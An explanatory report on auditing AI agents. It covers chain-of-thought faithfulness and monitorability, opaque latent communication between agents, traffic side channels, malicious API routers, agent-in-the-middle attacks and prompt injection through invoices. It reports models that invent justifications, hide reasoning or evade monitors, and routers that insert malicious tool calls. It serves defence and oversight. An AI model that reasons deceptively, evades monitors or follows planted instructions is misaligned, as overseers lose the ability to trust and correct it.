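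| Whether the register listed two companies | The clerk's memory, or a saved copy of the search | The register's full reply |
| Who else was involved | Emails, but seldom conversations or phone calls | Every request to a sub-agent and every answer |
| Why this account was chosen | The clerk's explanation, which may be mistaken or self-serving | The model's written reasoning, if the company kept it, which may not reflect how it reached the choice |
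| Whether the error is likely to happen again | The clerk's past work | Repeated runs with the same invoice and register entries |

The agent's log is clearly better evidence of what happened than a clerk's recollection. The agent is also easier to test than a clerk, since the company can run the same invoice through it 300 times. Neither source is conclusive about why the payment went to a particular account. The clerk may remember the decision, but a model asked a week later can only produce a new explanation from whatever records the company supplies.

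An agent is easier to audit than a human clerk only if the company has kept the agent's log. If the only record is a message that the agent paid fourteen invoices, the auditor has little else to examine except the bank statement, and would learn more from a clerk's emails.

An agent's actions are also hard to trace because there are so many of them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acts on another's behalf and knows more about the work than the person they act for. Monitoring is a standard remedy, but Kolt warns that it might not be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Even if a complete log contained the information the manufacturer was missing, the manufacturer would not have time to read it.

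A clerk who had paid Hartley Services every month for years might know about the other company and ask a colleague before sending the money. The invoice agent could also ask if its designers had told it to stop whenever the register returned two matches. Without that instruction, the log would list both companies, but the finance manager would probably not open it until the supplier complained.

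## Can people read an agent's reasoning and its messages to other agents?

A complete log of the Hartley payment would show both companies in the register and the account number the sub-agent returned, but not why the sub-agent returned that number. It may have overlooked the second company, or noticed it and treated it as a duplicate, and these errors need different fixes. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, might show which error occurred. If the sub-agent wrote "two results, probably the same firm, using the first", the auditor would have good reason to suspect that it had treated the second company as a duplicate.

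Written reasoning can also expose an attack. Models often state openly that they are following planted instructions, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of its examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a list of actions alone, that payment might look like any other.

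Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful reasoning in this text. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack in a single pass, so the model can continue a calculation beyond the top layer only by writing a word and reading it back in at the bottom. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they do not need to, though training could change this.

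A current model can probably match an invoice to a contract without writing anything down. For much routine office work, then, an auditor who reads the chain of thought is relying on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, so finding nothing suspicious there is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They added a cue to the prompt that pointed to one of the answers and, in cases where the cue influenced the model's choice, checked whether the chain of thought described that influence. It did so 59% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 7%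 for a DeepSeek model without that training.

In about two out of five cases, therefore, even the better model left out something that had affected its answer. The rate also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Developers have since replaced these models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

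A model can also use a cue without naming it. Suppose an email tells the invoice agent that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent writes "check the new account against the register" without mentioning the email. The test would count this as unfaithful, although the email clearly shaped what the agent wrote. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

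False explanations are a more serious problem than missing ones because they can mislead an auditor who reads the log. Exame also describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models often invented justifications for those answers instead of mentioning that they had used the hints.

### Monitorability since 2025

Much of the later research concerns monitorability, or how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect what an agent is doing from the available evidence. A chain of thought can help with this even if it doesn't fully describe the model's computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

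In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could unintentionally lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning in readable English. Rewarding shorter reasoning might cut out important steps, and rewarding reasoning that looks safe might teach the model to leave out whatever looks unsafe. New architectures might also remove the model's need to write out its reasoning at all.

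OpenAI was still optimistic in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot shape its reasoning when a user asks it to will probably also struggle to disguise that reasoning.

By September, this had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but found no evidence that it can hide reasoning inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, but concludes that auditing needs techniques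 beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the measurements. Astra performs a task, and a monitor model then answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint affected its answer. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or all of these. Its score combines two rates, which in the simplest form means

score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

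A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases. One that gets 80% of each kind right scores 0.64.

In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But they did worse on Astra's reasoning than on Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. The gap remained in a set of health questions that tested whether a patient's opinion influenced the model. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra did cite the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, and monitors that saw only actions and outputs generally did better with Astra than with Sol.

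The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves maths problems without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra has a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is even roughly right, people can rely much less than they could in 2025 on agents needing to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

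Later publications describe the same trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It measured what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control one, both of which it calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. The business magazine Inc. Russia, which covered the study, adds that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

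### Shortened and hidden reasoning

Written reasoning takes time and money because the provider has to generate every word. Inc. Russia reports that, in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A company handling millions of requests would have to pay for that extra computing power on each one.

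Users often see only a summary of an agent's reasoning, or none of it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues also see a risk in showing users the raw text. Developers might feel pressure to make it look safe to avoid legal or reputational trouble, and training for this could make it less informative. They don't recommend either showing or hiding the text. Hiding it also keeps it from outsiders who might exploit it.

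These are reasonable grounds for withholding raw reasoning from the public, but weaker grounds for withholding it from an auditor. A summary can leave out an important line, such as a remark that the register returned two matches. In the AI Security Institute's long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing altogether. The institute could generally understand the raw reasoning, but it was written in a compressed style and had more unclear phrases than the reasoning of earlier models.

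Even specialist evaluators depend on the access a developer gives them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each model wrote that it was being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The manufacturer in the invoice example would have less bargaining power than either organisation, and if its provider returns only summaries, its log cannot contain anything more detailed.

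### Agents that exchange numbers instead of text

The invoice agent and its sub-agent exchange sentences, which the company can save and read. Some researchers have built systems in which agents pass each other their internal numerical states instead. This is the most direct trade-off between efficiency and visibility, because the systems save time by skipping the text a person would read.

A model writes a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, converting its internal state into a choice of token at each step. The receiving model converts the tokens back into numbers. Writing is slow because the model has to produce the tokens in sequence, and it discards information. A choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal state of even a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, contains 1,024 numbers at each step.

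*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LatentMAS. Each agent feeds its internal state back in as its next input without choosing a token, for up to 80 steps. It then passes on its key-value cache, the stored numbers that let a transformer refer to earlier material without processing it again. The next agent places this cache in front of its own and continues from there, and only the last agent writes text.

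LatentMAS was tested on nine sets of questions in maths, science, common sense and programming. It was about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text. When the agents worked in sequence, it used 71% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 2.8% higher on average. When several specialists reported to a summarizer, it used 84% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 4.6% higher on average. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for Qwen3-8B agents working in sequence.

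| System | Accuracy | Tokens written | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.0% | 12,891 | 421 seconds |
| Four agents exchanging text | 53.3% | 38,596 | 2,808 seconds |
| Four agents exchanging internal states | 56.7% | 8,953 | 688 seconds |

The competition has 30 questions, so each step up in accuracy amounts to about one more correct answer. The time saving is therefore the firmer result. A single agent was even faster. Anyone who wants speed on this kind of task could start by using fewer agents, which would also leave less to audit.

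LatentMAS passes caches between agents that run the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) connects different models by training a small network to translate one model's cache and merge it into the other's. In one test, writing an 80-token message took 1,312 milliseconds, while merging the caches took 90, and the total time fell from 1,596 milliseconds to 445. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than with text messages. But the models were small, and the receiving model in the timed test answered only 43% of the questions correctly. Both papers mainly used exam questions and short programming problems, which differ greatly from the work of an agent that spends hours using tools.

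An observer of such a system can read the original question and the final answer, but the message between the agents is a large array of numbers. In the Hartley case, those numbers might have carried more than the sub-agent's sentence did, including the fact that there were two matches. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen works on this kind of communication, notes that short text messages may omit uncertainty and alternative hypotheses. Exchanging internal states might therefore have prevented the error. But if the payment had still gone wrong, an auditor could not have told from the message whether the sub-agent had passed on the second match. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the first model's misunderstanding led the second to a wrong answer, and an auditor would struggle to trace those errors too.

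Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" that converts each agent's internal states into text, to try to make the exchanges readable. On 300 medical questions, they found that these states occupied nearly the same region of the model's numerical space as the words written by text-based agents, which suggests the two carry similar meanings.

But their own theory implies that a short translation would be incomplete. Under an assumption about how models represent meaning, they estimate that internal steps can be up to 236 times as efficient as text for a model with 4 billion parameters. At that rate, a full translation of 40 steps would take about 9,400 tokens. The measured speed-ups are far smaller, so the estimate may be too high. If it is right, the company would lose the savings by producing a complete translation, and the auditor would still have to ask whether that translation was faithful.

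Three papers test whether receiving agents use the content of these messages. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) and *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) replace the message about one question with a message about another and compare the results. If the answers are just as good, the receiver was not relying on what the sender had worked out about that question. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to models that refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. An auditor who had stored the caches could use the same method to learn whether a sub-agent's message affected a payment, but not what the message meant.

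Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches without text could improve privacy by exposing less content. A casual reader would find a cache harder to read than text, but it is not encrypted, and someone with the right model could still use it. For now, a company that rents its model through an API usually cannot exchange caches because it has no access to the model's internal state. Liu proposes research on protocols that combine text with internal states. The invoice agent could then use internal states to compare documents, and use text for any message that changes where money goes.

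Single models may also be moving away from written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. This allows more reasoning between written words. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But its November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

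### Whether records of actions are enough

An auditor might reply that this matters little, because most audits concern what an agent did. A complete log for the invoice agent lists what it paid, to whom, when, under which limit and with whose approval, and includes every document the model received. That is enough to check most payment rules and to recover the money paid to the wrong company. OpenAI's evaluations also indicate that, for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any chain of thought.

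Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by the AI Security Institute in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled it, or the two models may tend to miss the same problems. In OpenAI's own tests, the chain of thought helped, so its value seems to depend on the task and the reader.

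But records of an agent's actions cannot show why it trusted a particular supplier. Suppose it pays a new company after reading an invoice, a contract and a friendly email from a salesman. The log would list all three documents whether the agent carefully compared the invoice with the contract or took the salesman's word for everything. The finance manager needs to know which it did before she lets it pay the next new supplier. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a model does poorly on a test and its actions alone do not show whether it did so deliberately.

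The company can replace some of these questions with ones it can answer from action records. Before each payment, it could require the agent to submit the contract clause and register entry it relied on, and have an ordinary program check that the company numbers match. This would have stopped the Hartley payment regardless of the sub-agent's reasoning.

For the new supplier, the company could use the method of the faithfulness experiments by removing the salesman's email, running the decision again many times, and checking whether the agent still pays. The result would be better evidence of the email's influence than the agent's explanation. But someone would first have to suspect the email, and the chain of thought, even if incomplete, may prompt that suspicion.

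## Who can read or alter what passes between an agent, its model and its tools?

An auditor who relies on an action log has to trust that nobody changed the messages before the company recorded them, and the company has to worry about who else read them. Someone watching the network sees only encrypted traffic, but can learn from its size and timing. A tool's operator reads every call the agent makes to that tool. A router's operator can read and rewrite everything that passes between the agent and its model, and someone between two agents could do the same to their messages.

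### Eavesdropping on encrypted traffic

TLS hides what a message says but not how long it is, because

encrypted size = original size + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. The length of one complete answer gives away little. But many services stream a model's reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. An eavesdropper therefore sees a long series of packet sizes and gaps, which reflects the lengths of the words and the pace at which the model produced them.

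In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal what a user asked a model about. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal to 28 models, 100 times each, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to detect the money laundering question from the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions they had not seen. On a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation without a false alarm and guessing scores about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

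Finding conversations on a target topic is harder in real surveillance because most conversations are about something else. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on that topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

This estimate is fragile. For four of those models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% if the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test conversations would cause that drop. It equals 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with 0.5 correct alarms, and 0.5/(0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5%. The absence of false alarms may therefore just be luck in a fairly small test. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projections, although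 they found that more training data improved the classifiers.

The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They have to choose a topic in advance and learn only whether a conversation is probably about it. This risk is small for the manufacturer, because few people would care that its agent is discussing invoices, but it is greater for a law firm whose agent is researching a secret takeover.

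Providers can disguise the traffic in several ways. The table shows how well each one protected GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

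Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had added protections, while some other providers had declined or not replied. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service too small to matter in practice. The scores for the 28 models all predate these fixes.

An agent could avoid much of the leak by not streaming responses, which Microsoft suggests to users concerned about privacy. Streaming mainly helps a person reading along, and a harness has to wait for a complete tool call before running it anyway. An eavesdropper would still see the length and timing of each of the agent's many exchanges. McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions, but they expect longer conversations to reveal more.

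### What a tool's operator can infer

A tool's operator can read the agent's calls without special access. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentMiner*, considered an operator who runs the tool correctly but tries to work out why the user wanted it. The operator knows what the tool does, which values the agent sent and what the tool returned, but never sees the user's request. Yao and colleagues had a language model guess the purpose of each call from this information and then combine the guesses.

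They tested this on ToolACE, an artificially generated set of conversations between users, agents and tools. Three other models judged whether each guess matched the user's request. On average, they accepted between 73% and 86% of the guesses, depending on which model had made them. In one example, the agent sent a diet-planning tool the user's age, weight, high blood pressure and prediabetes. Even without a model, the operator could easily infer from these details that the user was trying to manage a health problem.

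The experiment probably overstates what one operator would learn, because it gave that operator the whole series of calls. An agent that uses tools from five companies shows each of them only part of the task. The data also contained few sensitive tools. Only 204 of the 11,300 conversations included the word "health", and some of those were about the environment, so the results don't show how often a correct guess would be damaging. The manufacturer's main exposure is commercial. The operator of the supplier register could see which companies the manufacturer was about to pay, and a run of lookups in an unfamiliar industry might reveal a new product.

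Yao and colleagues proposed three defences but did not test them. Tools could use homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on data it cannot read, though every tool provider would have to adopt it. A trusted third party could forward calls anonymously, but this would add another intermediary. The agent could also send decoy requests to hide the real ones, but this would mean paying for the extra calls. A simpler precaution is to send less data. If the invoice agent had given the register only a company number, the operator would have learned less about the payment, and the agent would also have avoided the Hartley error.

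### How a router can change what an agent does

A router decrypts the traffic from one connection and encrypts it again for the next, so TLS doesn't warn the agent or the provider if the router changes something in between. Xie and colleagues describe how a dishonest operator could copy passwords and keys from the traffic, or rewrite a tool call on its way back to the agent. The rewritten call would still have the correct format, so the harness would run it like any other. The operator could also replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike, which would get past a check of web addresses alone. The operator could limit these attacks to certain conditions, so that a short test would find nothing.

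In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that do these things. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Blake Crosley's blog post about the study, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sealed-off environment and carried out every tool call that came back.

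Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. Two of these tried to avoid detection. One waited until it had handled 50 requests, and the other acted only when an agent was running autonomously on a project in one of two programming languages. Seventeen routers, all free according to Crosley, used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait in the traffic passing through them. One router used a planted key to take cryptocurrency.

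These rates describe an informal part of the market. Liu and colleagues did not sample randomly from all routers, and a large commercial service or a company's own gateway may be very different from a free router advertised in a forum. Even if the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. The study would also have missed any router that acts maliciously only under conditions the test never met.

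A router with an honest operator can also expose its users if it forwards their traffic to a service that someone else controls. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys to study this risk. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports that the decoys attracted around 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. The traffic through them used about 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running autonomously, so it could have carried out an altered tool call without asking anyone. The 401 figure counts opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks, and people whose traffic ends up on an unsecured server may not be typical agent users.

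In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 responses to ordinary programming and installation requests and confirmed no insertions of malicious code. If the responses were independent, the true rate for such requests would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But they chose services with English-language websites, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, which excludes many sellers of the kind Liu and colleagues used. They also sent each request on its own and never ran the tool calls that came back, so they would have missed any attack that waits for a real agent session.

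The researchers did find other discrepancies. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did when the test was repeated 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The operators might have added hidden text or counted tokens differently, and customers cannot tell which.

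Some routers may also have supplied a different model from the one requested. Seven of the ten low-priced routers gave answers that differed noticeably from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten others. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and altered instructions or settings could also explain the different answers. The test can also miss substitutions. In simulations, replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna raised a flag only 4% of the time. A company's log might therefore name a model that did not produce all of the answers.

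### Whether autonomy makes a hostile router more dangerous

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* argues that routers are most dangerous to agents that approve their own actions, because little prevents them from executing a reply the router has altered. The researchers placed their own router between four coding agents and their models, and tried each of 400 malicious tool calls in three programming tasks. In some runs, the router replaced the model's whole reply. In others, it added a call to the genuine reply or rewrote the model's explanation to match the new call. When running autonomously, the agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

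They also blocked none in the more cautious modes the researchers tested. Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model only to read files, but that instruction has no effect on a tool call that the router inserts after the model has replied. Automatic reviewers failed because their requests went through the same router. These reviewers included Claude Code's auto mode, which had caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

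The study left out the mode in which a person approves each action, so it does not measure how much harm autonomy adds. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, suggests that approval would stop some altered calls but not most. People would probably refuse fewer if the router had also rewritten the explanation. But one of the routers Liu and colleagues caught attacked only autonomous sessions, which suggests its operator thought a person might notice.

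The user may not learn of the attack from the results either. Across four models, inserting a malicious call lowered the agent's task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In most cases, a developer who checked only whether the program worked would find nothing wrong.

### Defences against a hostile router

A company can check tool calls on its own computers before running them. The July 2026 router study tested two such checks with Claude Code. A list of permitted web domains and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A separate model that reviewed each call, using a direct connection to its provider, blocked 39% to 64%. Both checks also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls the list blocked and 9% to 53% of those the reviewing models blocked.

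These checks work much better when the company already knows the right answer. If a router changes the account number in a payment, an ordinary program can compare the new number with the one in the contract and stop the payment, but a programming project has no contract that lists the correct commands. The checks also don't stop a router from copying what it reads.

If model providers signed their replies, the harness could detect any change to them. The provider would compute a signature from the reply using a secret key, and the harness would verify it with the matching public key before acting on the reply. A router that altered even a single digit could not produce a valid signature for the new text. But providers would have to adopt this, and Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that none enforced such a guarantee. Routers that translate replies from one provider's format into another's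 would also have to stop, because translation would invalidate the signatures.

The signature has to cover the request as well as the reply. Otherwise, a router could change the agent's question and return a genuine signed answer to the altered question. Wu and colleagues note that the protection depends on which parts of the exchange the provider signs and which signers the client trusts. Signing does not hide the contents of the exchange, so a router could still collect the manufacturer's contracts.

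Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that prevents both reading and alteration without help from the model provider. Only the code that carries messages runs inside a hardware enclave, an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Accounts and billing stay outside. Before the agent sends anything, a small program on its computer checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's code against the fingerprint of the published code. If they match, the program sends the message through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

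In tests, AEGIS stopped all four kinds of attack that had worked against an ordinary router. It added about six milliseconds per request, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to reply. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because the router's operator has to install the system, its customers have to run the checking program, and someone has to audit the code. The audit is necessary because a matching fingerprint shows which code is running, not whether it is safe. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make it easier to audit. When they planted ten flaws in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

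AEGIS still lets the operator see the length and timing of messages and the number of tokens, the kind of information the Whisper Leak classifiers used. The design also assumes that the hardware is sound and that the model provider is honest.

### Tampering with messages between agents

Agents on different servers may also send each other messages through intermediaries. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts the messages sent to one agent and uses another language model to write instructions for that agent, adjusting them as the conversation develops. The attacker cannot change the agents themselves or any messages sent to other agents.

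He and colleagues tested this on groups of GPT-4o agents built with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The attacker tried either to make the group produce a particular wrong result or to make it refuse to work. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. The table shows some of the results for AutoGen.

| How the agents communicated | Changed an answer in a biology quiz | Added an unwanted function to a program |
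|---|---|---|
| In a chain, each passing work to the next | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| In a tree, with lower agents reporting upwards | 40.7% | 90.4% |
| Everyone with everyone | 43.9% | 96.3% |
| Through random connections | 51.5% | 82.6% |

In a chain, the last agent hears only from the one before it, so no other agent can contradict a false message. Discussion helped in the biology quiz, where the other agents could recognise a wrong answer. It helped less with programs, probably because the extra function did not stop the rest of the code from working. When all the agents could talk to each other, targeting the third speaker instead of the second raised the attacker's success rate in the quiz from 43.9% to 95.3%.

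Stricter rules about what each agent may produce offered some protection. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play staff at a software company, intercepting messages to the "chief executive" or "chief product officer" never worked. He et al. attribute this to the goal and output that ChatDev specifies for each phase of the work. Intercepting messages to the agents involved in coding still succeeded 45% to 69% of the time.

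All of these rates apply only if the attacker already controls one agent's incoming messages. He and colleagues refer to known eavesdropping techniques but do not demonstrate how an attacker would gain that control, so the results don't show how often such attacks would occur. If the invoice agent and its sub-agent run on the same computer, an attacker would probably have to break into that computer first, and could then do worse than change a message. The condition is more realistic when agents from different companies communicate through an outside service.

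In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and tried it on newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini, it succeeded on 90% of one set of programming problems and 100% of another. Across their other tests, success ranged from 1.4% to 100%, depending on the framework, the task and how the agents communicated. The strongest models of 2026, which include neither of these, may be better at spotting suspicious instructions. But greater intelligence would not help an agent notice one changed digit in an account number, because the altered message would look normal.

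### Sending a message by several routes

MIRROR, the defence that Lun and colleagues propose, sends each finished message over several routes and accepts only the version that a majority of them deliver. With five routes, three carry the whole message and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from its text), and the other two carry only the digest. An attacker who controls two routes can alter the message and compute a matching digest, but the other three routes still deliver the original digest, so MIRROR rejects the altered version.

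Suppose each route independently has a 2% chance of being hostile, roughly the share of routers that Liu and colleagues caught inserting code. The chance that at least three out of five are hostile is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single route. But if all five routes depend on one provider, the risk is still 1 in 50, because whoever controls that provider controls every route. Lun and colleagues therefore advise against letting any one provider carry a majority of them. Companies may find this hard to check, since two providers that look separate may resell the same service.

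In the experiments, MIRROR stopped every attack when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes, a result that follows directly from its design. All the routes ran through one shared system, so the experiments did not test whether independent routes are available in practice.

MIRROR needs no extra model calls. In the tests with Gemini, using another model to judge each message took 35 times as many tokens as using no defence, and in some of the other tests such a judge blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs. MIRROR does use more bandwidth and add some delay. It also makes messages less private, because three routes carry the full text instead of one. If each route has a 2% chance of exposing the message to a hostile operator, using three raises the overall chance to about 6%.

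The method would not work without changes on the connection between an agent and its model. If the agent sent the same prompt through five routers, the model would probably generate five different replies, and the harness would have no majority to accept. The provider would have to generate one reply and send it by several routes, but signing that reply would be easier.

Agents can also sign their messages to each other. Lun and colleagues consider this burdensome because companies would have to issue, store and replace secret keys within agent software, which can leak information. Managing keys across many organisations is difficult, but the objection is weaker for a single company, whose harness could keep the key where the model can't access it. A signed message also needs only one route. Neither signing nor replication helps if a prompt injection has already compromised the sending agent,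 because that agent would sign or replicate the attacker's message itself.

### The company's own gateway

A company may run its own gateway, a router that all its agents must use. The gateway lets the company manage access keys and spending in one place and record what the agents send and receive. This record is valuable to an auditor because the agents cannot edit it, and they cannot avoid being recorded if the company blocks every other connection to a model.

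The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to keep this record, which gives it the same access as a hostile router. It handles every prompt, contract and credential that the agents send. An attacker who broke into it could change tool calls throughout the company, whereas breaking into one agent's computer would usually give control of only that agent.

A router can expose credentials even when its operator is honest. LiteLLM is the most widely used open-source router software, with more than 240 million downloads from one distribution site. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, according to the July router study. Wu and colleagues also mention a flaw in LiteLLM that could expose the credentials it manages.

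Moving the gateway into an AEGIS-type enclave would protect the messages, but the company could no longer read them there, which is one of the gateway's purposes. The company could instead keep the log on each agent's computer, but then anyone who took over that computer could falsify the log. It could also put the logging code inside the enclave. That would give auditors more code to check, and the company would still have to protect the stored log.

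Signed replies would suit a company gateway better because the gateway could still read and record everything, while each agent could detect any change to the model's answer. Until providers offer such signatures, the manufacturer can protect its payments by using a computer outside the gateway's control to check each account number against the contract.

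## How can an agent's authority be misused?

Secure connections don't stop anyone from misusing the permissions an agent already has. An outsider can misuse them through a document the agent reads, a tool it calls or a credential it holds. The agent's operator can misuse them directly, because the agent is supposed to do what its operator asks. Separately, agents sometimes exceed their authority without any attacker.

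### Why a model may follow instructions in an invoice

The model receives the finance manager's instruction and the text of the invoice in the same prompt, as one sequence of tokens, with markers added by the harness to show where each begins and ends. Training makes the model more likely to obey the manager and to treat the invoice as material to work on, but a well-worded invoice can overcome this tendency.

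Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models do not separate commands from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way the database attacks can be, and advised organisations to limit the damage it can do.

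An agent also can't ignore every instruction in an invoice, because the manager would want it to follow some of them, such as "Please quote reference 4471 with your payment." And the attack could be a statement rather than an instruction, such as "Our bank details have changed."

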